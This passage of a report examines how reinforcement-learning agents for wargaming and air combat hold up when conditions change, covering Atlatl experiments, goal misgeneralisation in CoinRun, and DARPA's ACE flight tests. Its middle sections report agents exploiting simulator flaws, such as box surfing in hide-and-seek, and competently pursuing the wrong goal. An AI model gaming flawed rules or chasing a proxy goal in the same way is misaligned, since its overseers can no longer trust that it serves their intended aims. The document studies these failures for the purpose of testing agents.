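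The agent did worse in a deliberately unfair scenario, in which one side had two infantry units and the other had a single unit behind a line of mountains. It won every game against Goal Rush as the stronger side, but as the weaker side it drew 70% and lost the rest. During training as the weaker side, it never won more than 35% of games, even against an opponent that moved at random. Palma and colleagues suggest that the weaker side so rarely gains an advantage in self-play that the agent never learns to use one. This is a serious weakness in the method because military planners often have to plan for the weaker side.

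Palma and colleagues used a *recurrent* network, which passes its input through the same layers several times. They hoped an agent trained on a small map could play on a larger one by running more passes, but its win rate fell as the maps grew, and extra passes made no difference.

The script that Black used at the US Naval Postgraduate School is a stronger opponent. His simulator, Atlatl, is a simple combat model with infantry units on a hexagonal grid. Under the script, Pass-Agg, a unit attacks if an enemy is next to it. If not, and its side's total strength is at least equal to the enemy's, it moves to the hexagon that brings it closest to both an enemy and a city. Otherwise, it heads for the nearest city. Black says that these rules produce human-like moves and reasonably good scores.

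### Performance falls as the board grows

Black trained a separate agent for each board size from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12, and every game began from a new random position. The number of units per side grew with the board, from two or three on the smallest to between six and twelve on the largest. Each agent trained for 10 million steps against Pass-Agg and then played 100,000 test games against it. A side's score is the points it earns for holding the city and damaging the enemy, minus the other side's points. This table shows average scores against Pass-Agg. "Local view" and "whole board" are two ways of presenting the position to the agent.

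| Board | Agent, local view | Agent, whole board | Pass-Agg itself | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 | −724 |
| 8 × 8 | −395 | −886 | 131 | −948 |
| 10 × 10 | −620 | −1,116 | 135 | −1,158 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 | −1,365 |

The Pass-Agg script scores above zero against itself, so the side under test must have a built-in advantage, and an agent has to beat the script's score rather than zero. Games on larger boards also last longer and offer more points, so agents' scores should be compared only on the same board. The better agent closes 96% of the gap between random play and the script's score on the 6 × 6 board, but only about 30% on the 12 × 12 board.

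The agent's losses on boards of 6 × 6 and larger are more informative than its wins on the 5 × 5 board. An agent trained against the scripted opponent Pass-Agg can learn that script's particular mistakes, so beating it doesn't show that the agent would do well against other opponents. On the larger boards, the agent lost despite this advantage.

Board size is only part of the explanation. Black and Darken (2024, *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*) trained agents on a 10 × 10 board for only 2 million steps, with two to four units per side and the same starting position every time. The agents scored 1,071 with a local view and 1,096 with a view of the whole board, while the script scored 814. The script's score hardly varied over 1,000 games because combat in Atlatl involves no chance and the start was fixed. An agent could therefore do well by learning one good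 sequence of moves. When there were more units and the starting position changed each game, agents had to learn how to fight in general, and 10 million steps were not enough.

The same number of training steps also covers fewer games on a larger board, because each step is one unit's decision. If no units are lost, a game takes about 15 decisions on the 3 × 3 board and over 200 on the 12 × 12 board, so the 10 million training steps cover roughly 670,000 games on the small board but only about 46,000 on the large one.

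Much longer training might reverse the result. The Generals.io agent beats the best humans on maps of up to 23 × 23 cells, though it moves only one stack of troops at a time. It trained for about 40 billion turns, 4,000 times the 10 million steps that Black's agents had. Black's results are best read as showing what agents can learn in Atlatl with that much training, rather than the largest scenario an agent can learn.

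### How many games a simulator allows

The simulator for Generals.io runs more than 40 million turns a second, whereas *Command* ran 85 steps a second in Frazer-Nash's tests. If each game lasts the full 10,800 steps that the developers allowed, one game takes about 127 seconds, and one cloud computer can play about 20,000 games in a 30-day month. At that rate, one computer would need about 230 years to play 57 million games, the number of Go games KataGo learned from.

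The same calculation for the other simulators gives these figures:

| Simulator and computers | Games in 30 days | Time for 57 million games |
|---|---|---|
| *Command*, one cloud computer | 20,000 | 230 years |
| StarCraft II, 35 processes | 384,000 | 12 years |
| RET, one cloud computer | 800,000 | 6 years |
| OpSim, 39 processes | 3.5 million | 16 months |

The figure for *Command* is uncertain. It would be higher if games end early, but lower if Frazer-Nash counted a separate step for each unit. It did so for RET, where its count works out at about 2,270 steps per episode even though an episode has at most 360 time steps. If it did the same for *Command*, with 11 Red units, the computer can play fewer than 2,000 full-length games a month.

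Using more computers shortens training but doesn't make it cheaper. Finishing 57 million games of *Command* in a month would take about 2,800 machines, and Frazer-Nash needed the paid Professional Edition to run the simulator without graphics. Red Force Response reached 91% after only 17,587 episodes because it had to learn just one scenario. Training becomes prohibitively expensive when an agent must handle many scenarios, or when it must be retrained after each change to a scenario.

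Del Rio, Szehr and Antonucci, writing in the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems*, argue that reinforcement learning's superhuman results in games transfer only partially to practical wargaming. Those results depended on money, data and software that wargaming organisations often lack. Highly realistic simulators also tend to respond slowly, which makes training times impractical. Del Rio and colleagues also adapted several reinforcement learning methods to *Command*, as a proof of concept that agents can train there.

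Other developers' experience supports the point about software. Goecks and colleagues wanted a simulator that a program could control, and that ran faster than real time and in many parallel copies, with variable starting conditions and realistic terrain and weapons. They found none that met all these requirements, so they had to adapt both StarCraft II and OpSim.

The argument about computing time may weaken as training methods improve. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games as the previous Stratego program. A similar reduction would cut the 230 years for *Command* to about eight, which is still too long for a single computer but feasible with a hundred.

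### Simpler simulators

One remedy is to train in a faster, less detailed simulator, known as a *surrogate*. RET ran 735 steps per second and *Command* ran 85, but the scenarios and the number of parallel copies also differed.

RET gains speed by leaving out factors such as fuel, food, fatigue, morale, experience and maintenance. The Red agent's plan has aircraft wait at the edge of missile range, which would burn fuel in reality but uses none in RET. The plan might still work with real aircraft, but the 91% win rate is no evidence either way. Frazer-Nash's developers intend RET to be used alongside a more detailed simulator such as *Command*, where staffs could replay the agent's plan to check it. The developers ran a different scenario in each simulator, so their results don't show whether a plan learned in RET would still win in *Command*.

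Atlatl is an even simpler surrogate. In Black's experiments, all units were infantry that could move or attack only one hexagon away, and the only terrain feature was a city. A policy that wins there has learned to mass units and hold a city, but it has learned nothing about artillery, supply or hidden enemies.

### Simpler observations

Another remedy is to simplify what the agent observes. Black's local view is always a 7 × 7 grid centred on the unit about to move. The inner 5 × 5 cells show the surroundings exactly. Each of the 24 cells around the edge summarises a 15-degree sector of the map farther away by adding up what lies in it, with less weight given to more distant units.

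This discards information, so two weak units in one sector can look the same as one strong unit, and a weak unit nearby can look like a strong one far away. An agent with this view can react well to a fight next to it, but it will have trouble telling whether a distant force is a threat or a few stragglers.

The local view still beat the whole-board view at every size, including 3 × 3. On a board that small, everything fits inside the exact part of the view, so the gain cannot come from ignoring irrelevant detail. Black suggests that centring the view on the moving unit made learning easier, because a local situation then looks the same wherever it occurs on the board.

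### Hierarchies of agents

A *hierarchical* agent divides decisions between levels, as an army does. A higher level sets goals for a lower level, which chooses the individual moves. The higher level has less to learn because it makes fewer decisions, each with a longer-lasting effect.

Black first tried two levels of control on a 10 × 10 board with six or nine units per side. A learned "manager" directed each group of three units by choosing one of 49 areas on the map, each made up of a hexagon and the two rings of hexagons around it. The units moved there by script, attacked enemies they met on the way, and followed Pass-Agg once inside. The manager chose a new area only when all its surviving units had arrived.

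Black trained five managers, each for 10 million steps on its own set of ten starting positions, and tested each on the same set. Their average score against Pass-Agg was 490, compared with −1 for Pass-Agg itself and −603 for an agent that controlled every unit directly. The managers' scores varied widely, and one averaged only 13. Black could not train a manager to beat the script when every game began from a new starting position.

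Learning was efficient, but managers had less control over their units. A manager could not recall a group partway if the situation changed, or send one unit left and two right. A unit also ignored almost everything outside its area while inside it.

Black then built a three-level hierarchy, in which a commander directed managers and managers directed units. It played on a 20 × 20 board with 9 to 27 units per side and a new position in every game. The agent at each level could choose among several scripted and learned behaviours. For each behaviour, a network predicted the final score, and the agent used the behaviour with the highest prediction. In an earlier test without a hierarchy, Black and Darken had found that choosing among behaviours in this way scored 62.6% better than the best single behaviour.

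Here the mixture did badly. These are the average scores over 10,000 games against Pass-Agg:

| Commander | Manager | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pass-Agg | 94 |
| Script | Script | City-seeking script | −9 |
| Script | Script | Pass-Agg | −152 |
| Script | Script | Mixture | −921 |
| Mixture | Mixture | Mixture | −949 |
| Learned | Learned | Learned | −1,670 |

Adding two scripted levels of command above Pass-Agg lowered its score from 94 to −152, so the orders hurt performance even with no learning involved. Replacing Pass-Agg with the mixture at the lowest level then lowered the score by another 769 points. Also using the mixture at the upper two levels made little further difference.

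The prediction networks may be part of the cause. Each one predicted the final score assuming the agent would keep to one behaviour until the end of the game. But the agent could switch behaviours at every decision, so many of the predictions were about games it never played. The predictions were also less accurate at the higher levels than for individual units.

Black suggests several other causes. The new managers chose among nine areas instead of 49 and had a coarser view of the map. He had tuned each component separately but never the complete system. Training was slow, so each learned commander trained for only 1 million steps. He had doubled the length of the board and introduced random starting positions at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which change hurt performance.

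The cause most relevant to reliability is that mistakes pass down the hierarchy. A poor order from the commander can put a manager in a situation unlike those it trained on, and the manager's poor orders can then do the same to the units. Because the agent's upper levels create this distribution shift, it can happen even when the opponent and the kind of scenario are unchanged. Developers who have tested each level separately therefore still have to test the whole agent.

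## Experiments that change the conditions after training

The most direct way to test whether a policy still works under changed conditions is to freeze it, alter one condition and measure it again. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *zero-shot generalisation* as coping with new conditions without any practice in them. Unlike the attacks on KataGo, most of the experiments below involve no opponent trained to beat the agent. Some agents still lost nearly all of their performance, and the size of a change was a poor predictor of the harm it did.

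### A different aircraft

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open-source simulator of air combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles. The policy chooses changes of heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire. A conventional flight controller, with its own settings for each type of aircraft, turns these choices into movements of the rudder, throttle and other controls.

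Sun and Tan used one policy that had trained only in the F-16 and another that had trained in five types of aircraft. Each frozen policy then flew 960 one-on-one fights in each type against the same rule-based opponent. These are the win rates in per cent:

| Policy | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in F-16 | 52.8 | 47.4 | 22.0 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.0 |
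| Same, with F-16 controller settings throughout | 53.1 | 24.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 21.2 |
| Trained in all five | 65.9 | 52.9 | 33.5 | 77.1 | 47.1 | 55.3 |
| Same, with F-16 controller settings throughout | 65.6 | 35.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 29.4 |
| Rule-based baseline | 31.9 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 44.3 | 8.8 | 20.0 |

The F-16 policy's win rate drops from 52.8% in the F-16 to 22.0% in the F/A-18. Unfamiliarity with the aircraft explains only part of this drop. The F/A-18 is also harder to win with in this simulator, and the F-22 is easier. Even the policy trained in the F/A-18 won only 33.5% of its fights there, and the rule-based baseline also did much worse in it than in the F-16.

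Comparing the two policies in the same aircraft is fairer. In the four types that were new to it, the F-16 policy's win rate averaged 7 percentage points lower than the five-aircraft policy's. But it was also 13 points lower in the F-16, the only aircraft it had trained in, so the five-aircraft policy must have some advantage besides familiarity. Training in several aircraft may have taught it better tactics, or its training run may just have gone well. The rise in the mean from 47.0% to 55.3% therefore doesn't measure how much unfamiliarity lowers the win rate.

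The controller settings mattered far more. When every aircraft used the F-16's settings, the F-16 policy won none of its fights in the F-22, compared with 80.1% when the settings matched the aircraft. The five-aircraft policy won 0.3%, even though its training had included the F-22. The neural network was the same in both conditions, so the failure came from the controller. The policy could therefore fly a new aircraft without retraining only if somebody had already tuned the controller for that aircraft.

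Sun and Tan caution that only aggregate results survived from this older experiment, so they can't show how much the win rates would vary between training runs. They therefore offer the table as evidence about controllers, not as a comparison of training methods. Their simulator also simplifies radar and missiles and only partly models electronic warfare, terrain and weather. The test changed the aircraft but kept most of the surrounding combat conditions the same.

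### A different scenario

In *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) trained an agent at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment to fly as a wingman, holding a set position relative to a lead aircraft. In training, the leader always flew straight, and the agent made one decision a second. In the test, the frozen agent made ten decisions a second and had 600 seconds to get within 250 metres of its position. It succeeded in 7,597 of 9,000 runs (84%).

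Strand and colleagues also tried a leader that made several turns, and the agent kept formation most of the time. They judged this by watching and give no success rate. The agent may have kept formation because it observes only the course and speed of its assigned position, and the distance and bearing to it. At any moment, a turning leader therefore looks the same to the agent as one flying straight on that course, so the scenario changed much less for the network than for the people watching.

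The choice of observations also mattered in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025), which trained agents for pursuit games on many maps and tested them on ten unseen maps. The agents observed their shortest-path distances to places on the map. Agents given map coordinates instead performed significantly worse on the unseen maps. A shortest-path distance means the same thing on every map, but the same coordinates may mark a corridor on one map and a wall on another.

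Even with the same settings, about half of the wingman training runs produced an agent that had apparently learned nothing. A successful test therefore applies only to the saved policy, because repeating the training may not reproduce it.

### Fewer available actions

In war, equipment breaks and commanders forbid options that the rules would allow. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, tested what happens when an agent trained by self-play loses some of its legal actions. Most of the experiments use Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards and three actions, or versions with up to 40 cards. A *mask* deletes actions from the agent's options before it chooses. The removal is either random or targeted, in which case a second program learns which deletions hurt the agent most.

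In the 40-card game, the agent averaged −0.09 units a hand with all its actions available, −0.63 with a mask that removed actions at random and −3.00 with a mask that targeted them. Kujur also ran the standard game with both masks changing the same number of decision points, about 65, to check that the targeted mask's larger effect didn't come just from removing more actions. The agent averaged −1.03 under the random mask and −2.32 under the targeted one.

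The difference comes from where the deletions fall. Deleting the best action at one decision point costs roughly

(chance of reaching that point) × (value of the best action − value of the action taken instead)

Many random deletions do little harm because the agent seldom reaches that point or has another action that is nearly as good. A targeted mask is designed to remove actions at points that the agent reaches often and where the alternatives are much worse. Similarly, a radio that fails at random for an hour a day may do little harm, but an enemy who jams it during the hour of the attack could decide the battle. An attacker that could not see the agent's private card still lowered the agent's average to −1.71, compared with −0.98 for random removal in the same set of tests.

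These figures overstate the immediate damage to a frozen policy, because the agent and its opponent both kept learning under the mask. Kujur tested a frozen policy separately in standard Leduc poker. When the mask appeared only during evaluation, the agent's average fell from +0.05 to −0.58. When training continued under the mask, it fell to −2.65. The extra training probably hurt the agent because the opponent was also learning and could exploit the moves the agent was now forced to make. This comparison does not include a random mask, so it is unclear how much more targeted removal harms a frozen policy than random removal does.

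Losing an action can also be harmless. In a chase on a 5 × 5 grid, Kujur permanently removed the prey's ability to move up. The prey learned other routes and scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 when it had all its moves. Targeted removal, which deleted different moves in different places, cut its score to −0.58. Agents in these games have at most five actions, and an agent that commands many units may have more substitutes for a lost action.

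### The right skills for the wrong goal

An agent can keep its skills in new conditions and still fail because it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only if it reaches a coin. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and continued skilfully to the end of the level.

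They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, when an agent acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. "Goal" here describes a pattern in the agent's behaviour and implies nothing about intentions. The developers correctly rewarded only reaching the coin, but going right earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such a case *goal-environment ambiguity*, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it.

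Identifying the goal an agent has learned is difficult. In training, the coin always lay beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the network that estimated the value of each position during training gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so a developer who relied on them would have expected the agent to stop.

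In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, there were two chests for every key. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of them. It had learned to collect keys, which had always limited how many chests it could open. An agent trained in campaigns where fuel was short might likewise keep seizing depots when it already has plenty of fuel.

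A planning staff could find it harder to notice that an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal than that it is incompetent. Suppose the enemy headquarters is in the largest town in every training scenario, and the agent learns to take the largest town. If the headquarters is in the hills next time, the agent will still mount a well-organised attack on the town. More tests on the original scenarios would not reveal the problem.

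The formal definition doesn't give testers a ready-made measure. Langosco and colleagues compare the explanation that an agent pursues some reward with the explanation that it follows a fixed rule without any goal. An agent misgeneralises if the first explanation fits its behaviour better and its test reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never specify what counts as low. They calculated the comparison in a small grid world and concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

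More varied training can help, but the amount of variation needed differs between games. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. With standard training, the mouse kept favouring the corner until the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the training mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of the keys-and-chests game, but only 1% in a third game.

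Part of their explanation is arithmetic. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the right and wrong goals require different actions in a share α of training levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. If training normally ends within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with that policy. With α at 1%, its average score in training may be 0.99. If the two goals require different actions in every situation in use, the same policy may score close to 0.

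Researchers are still working on how to predict which goal an agent will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to predict this from the agent's training history. It trains agents to seek one object, or two objects in successive stages, and then records which they choose when a new environment contains both.

### Flaws in the simulator's rules

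A simulator's rules can contain errors that an agent can exploit, as when the US Army laboratory's agent drove armoured vehicles over impassable terrain. Optimisers that do not use reinforcement learning find such loopholes too. One was Eurisko, a program written by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. In 1981, Lenat entered a fleet designed by Eurisko in a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a wargame about space fleets. Eurisko developed its designs using rules of thumb, which it could also revise, and tested them in simulated battles.

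Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The game had several hundred rules and the tournament was a six-round knockout, according to an abstract quoted in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*. In K. Eric Drexler's account, which Nick quotes in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, the other players laughed at the strange fleet before they lost to it.

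A fleet list posted by collins355 in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* has 96 ships, 75 of them armoured missile ships built into small asteroids, whereas popular retellings describe a swarm of agile little ships. Housman (1982) supports the list in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, writing that "rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won the 1981 tournaments instead of the sleek warships many had expected. Some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result, and he proposed rule changes to restore the balance.

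Eurisko won again in 1982 under changed rules. Accounts differ on whether it had found a new strategy or its old one still worked, so the second win is weak evidence that it could adapt.

Eurisko's fleet made sense in a tournament, where it only had to win under the rules, but a navy would have been wrong to use the result to decide what to build. When a strange plan wins in a combat simulation, the organisation that owns the simulation has a reason to inspect the rules that made it win. Eurisko's win showed the tournament's organisers what needed fixing.

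*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes how learning agents found an error in simulated physics. Teams of hiders and seekers played hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps. Later, the seekers began "box surfing", climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground.

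The hiders then learned to lock the boxes in place before the seekers could use them. This defence made sense against a threat that exists only in the simulator, but it would waste time in a physically correct arena. So a flaw in a simulator can also distort the behaviour of the side that never exploits it.

The seekers had played well over 100 million games before they started box surfing. If the developers had stopped training at 100 million games, they would have seen no box surfing to alert them to the flaw. Agents in slow combat simulators play far fewer games, so they may miss flaws that a later, longer training run would find.

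Moving the frozen policy to a different simulator would be one way to look for such dependence. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) lists this transfer among the field's technical challenges. No simulator appears in more than three of the studies it reviews, and many are custom-built. Strand and colleagues' own simulator leaves out gravity and air pressure. They designed their system so that another simulator could replace it, but left that test for later.

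### Domain randomisation

The usual way to prepare an agent for changed conditions is *domain randomisation*. The developers list the conditions that might vary, such as starting positions, terrain or sensor range, and decide which values each can take. The simulator draws new values for every training game, and the agent learns to maximise its average score across the games. Because the settings keep changing, the agent is less likely to learn to rely on any one of them.

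Training in varied conditions can work well. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a drone-racing policy trained on many different tracks that then flew new ones without further training, in simulation and on real hardware. In *BVR Sim*, the policy trained in five aircraft did better even in the F-16, so variety in training doesn't have to reduce performance in familiar conditions.

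But randomisation only varies the conditions that developers thought to vary. CoinRun generated many different levels, and its agent coped with new obstacles, but nobody had varied the position of the coin. The hide-and-seek developers randomised the arena, but the seekers still learned to surf on boxes because the same physics applied in every version. If a combat simulator stops tracking aircraft behind a certain ridge, varying the radar's range will not stop the agent from learning to rely on that ridge.

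Agents sometimes also cope with changes they did not train on, but developers can't count on it. *ASGARD* (2026) compares two defences meant to keep a drone flying when something tampers with its controls. Both trained only on tampering with pitch, the up-and-down tilt of the nose. When the tampering affected roll instead, one defence completed 80% of its missions and the other 18%. When it affected thrust, they completed 60% and 50% respectively. A developer could not have predicted the size of either gap from the pitch results alone.

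As the list of conditions grows, an agent can practise a smaller share of their combinations. Ten conditions with five settings each have almost 10 million combinations, and one computer running *Command* at 20,000 games a month would need about 40 years to play each once. An agent doesn't need to see them all, because it can often interpolate, but it will have little experience of any particular combination that turns out to matter. Gorton and colleagues found that most air-combat studies randomise starting positions or speeds, and some also randomise the number of aircraft. They conclude that it isn't feasible to implement, or even predict, every condition that might come up in pilot training.

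Random variation during training is also weak protection against an enemy who chooses the conditions. To defend against targeted removal of actions, Kujur randomly removed actions during training. The agent's average improved from −2.45 to −1.82, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. A second defence, which trained the agent with a set of random masks, did not help.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a more selective way of choosing training levels. They trained the agent on levels with high *regret*, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. If the mouse heads for the corner regardless of the cheese, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so it gets more practice on them. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, every version of this method taught the agent the right goal when only 1% of the generated levels had the cheese elsewhere, while plain randomisation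 needed about 10%.

Calculating regret, though, requires the best possible score. The most reliable version calculated that score exactly for each maze, which nobody can do for a realistic combat scenario. A version that used the best score achieved so far did worse than plain randomisation in the keys-and-chests game, because the agent seldom achieved a high score in the levels that mattered. The method also needs a level generator that can produce the revealing cases, and a reward that is correct in them. It can find rare cases among the variations developers have made possible, but not weapons or tactics that their simulator cannot represent.

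## Flight tests of agents trained in simulation

Developers can vary the conditions in a simulator widely, but they may still leave out delays, gusts and faulty data that an agent would meet in a real aircraft. The public record of one line of American air-combat agents runs from simulated dogfights in 2020 to real fighters in 2026. The agents moved from each stage to the next without a reported accident, but they kept several of the advantages they had in the simulator.

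The work began under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). ACE used the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as a test problem for building pilots' trust in automated combat.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials first, to reduce the risk of the larger programme. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent from the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4 in the August 2020 final. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and flew in a virtual-reality headset. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports that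 Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

The Lockheed Martin agent was a hierarchy with three low-level policies, each able to fight a whole battle alone. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two attacked from any direction, and one took more risks than the other. A fourth policy, the selector, chose among the three ten times a second, and the chosen policy set the stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second.

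Pope and colleagues froze the low-level policies before they trained the selector. Against every opponent they tried, the full agent won at least as often as the best low-level policy did alone. The selector learned from fights in which the agent switched between policies, unlike the networks in Black's mixture of behaviours, which did badly in Atlatl.

The simulation made things easy for an agent. It supplied the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. The pilot's headset was meant to display matching information, but the pilot had to read it while flying. The gun was also simpler than a real one. An agent did damage whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone ahead of the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

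(3000 − d) / 2500

This is highest at 500 feet, so an agent gains by getting very close. Heron's agent won mainly through accurate head-on gun attacks. Defense News reports that the agents had not yet learned to follow the rules for combat training or safety rules, such as those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet. DeMay and colleagues themselves call the perfect information unrealistic.

Two 5–0 results are unlikely to be luck, but five fights give a person little time to learn. Heron's opponent survived the opening passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane of the fight. The pilot still lost, and the match ended before anyone could find out whether the tactic would have worked with practice.

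Pope and colleagues also found that running the same agent on a different type of graphics processor could turn a win into a loss, or the reverse, from identical starting positions. The outputs differed by only about 0.000001, but the differences accumulated over thousands of actions. They suspect that the processors round numbers differently. They retrained the policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two, so that the agent would behave the same way on both processors. Test results therefore apply to a policy together with the hardware that runs it, and an aircraft's computer is seldom the one used in the tests.

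### Twenty-one flights in the X-62A

DARPA had planned to fly the agents in small drones next, but went straight to the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) estimates that this saved a year or more. In December 2022, three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own agents in the X-62A, with simulated opponents and weapons. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

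In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks, sometimes starting from a disadvantage. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots aboard the X-62A were ready to switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA's *ACE* reports that the combat demonstrations continued in 2024.

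Hefron and the school's commandant, James Valpiani, declined to tell reporters how often the agents had won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely, and the flights did show that. They also showed that a policy trained in simulation can control a real fighter through violent manoeuvres, which was still uncertain in 2020. But without a win count, outsiders can't judge how well the agents fought.

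A win count would also be hard to interpret. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The pilots switched between agents in the air, and the Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could swap the onboard software within minutes. These changes are useful for developing agents, but a total would mix results from several developers' agents, before and after repairs, rather than measure one frozen policy over 21 trials.

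The 21 flights are also too few to establish safety. Even if they had all used one unchanged system and none had needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. Pilots accept much less risk than that from an aircraft, so the flights support further testing with a pilot on board rather than flying without one.

### Where flight differed from simulation

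The agents kept one of their main advantages from 2020. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains that an agent in the ACE flights received data about its adversary directly and did not have to find the adversary with sensors. He estimates in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this data amounted to fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors could produce megabits every second. A radar warning receiver can also report threats that don't exist, and an infrared camera can lose a target that has little contrast with the sky. Search adds that the X-62A had not yet faced jamming or an uncooperative adversary.

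So the flights tested one part of the simulator gap, the difference between how the simulated F-16 and the real one respond to commands. They did not test whether an agent could fight when its information was uncertain.

Even with this help, the gap changed how the agents fought. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a company account by one of the engineers, says one of the most significant lessons was that simulation and flight do not match one-to-one. On early flights, the pilots found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance to the target. The engineers added this constraint to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

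The agent's aggression is not surprising if its training resembled the 2020 trials, in which the simulated gun did the most damage at 500 feet. Shield AI's flight rules required at least 1,000 feet between aircraft, so an agent that had learned to attack from close range would have to unlearn part of its best tactic before it could fly with people.

Shield AI also required an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage, and to die in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. These are sensible thresholds for deciding which agents may fly. But the company gives no matching figures from real flights, so readers cannot tell how much performance the agents lost when they left the simulator.

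*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a smaller project, an interceptor that must fly into another aircraft while keeping it in its camera's view. The first real flights were hard to interpret because either the policy, which had learned in a simulator, or the vision system, which had to find the target, could have caused a miss.

The developers separated the two by giving the policy a *virtual target*, a set of coordinates with no aircraft there. The policy flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one. It could intercept the virtual target, and the flights looked much like the simulated ones, so the developers concluded that the controller had transferred. The flights do not show that the complete system transferred, because they did not test its perception.

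The flights also exposed two easily missed assumptions in the training. The policy had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but the aircraft in earlier flights delivered it only 10 to 20 times a second. Each training engagement also ended when the interceptor reached the target, but in the air the interceptor flew on through the virtual target, lost sight of it, and turned violently to find it again. The policy had never trained on what comes after a hit, so it was extrapolating. A combat agent whose simulated fights stop at the first kill could have the same problem when a second enemy is still flying.

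Developers can use what they learn in flight tests to correct the simulator and train the agent again. Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School did this in the Have Remy project with an agent that evades missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the agent trained on billions of simulated missions and flew more than 100 test points (planned checks, each of one condition). Engineers adjusted the simulation to match the real behaviour of the aircraft, the X-62A, and could send it an updated agent within hours.

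The project also tested software that monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. This is promising because it could warn a pilot that the agent has left familiar conditions. Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer", but The Aviationist's account includes no evasion rate and no measure of how closely flight matched simulation. Each correction also produces a new policy, which needs its own tests.

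### Intercepts with a live sensor

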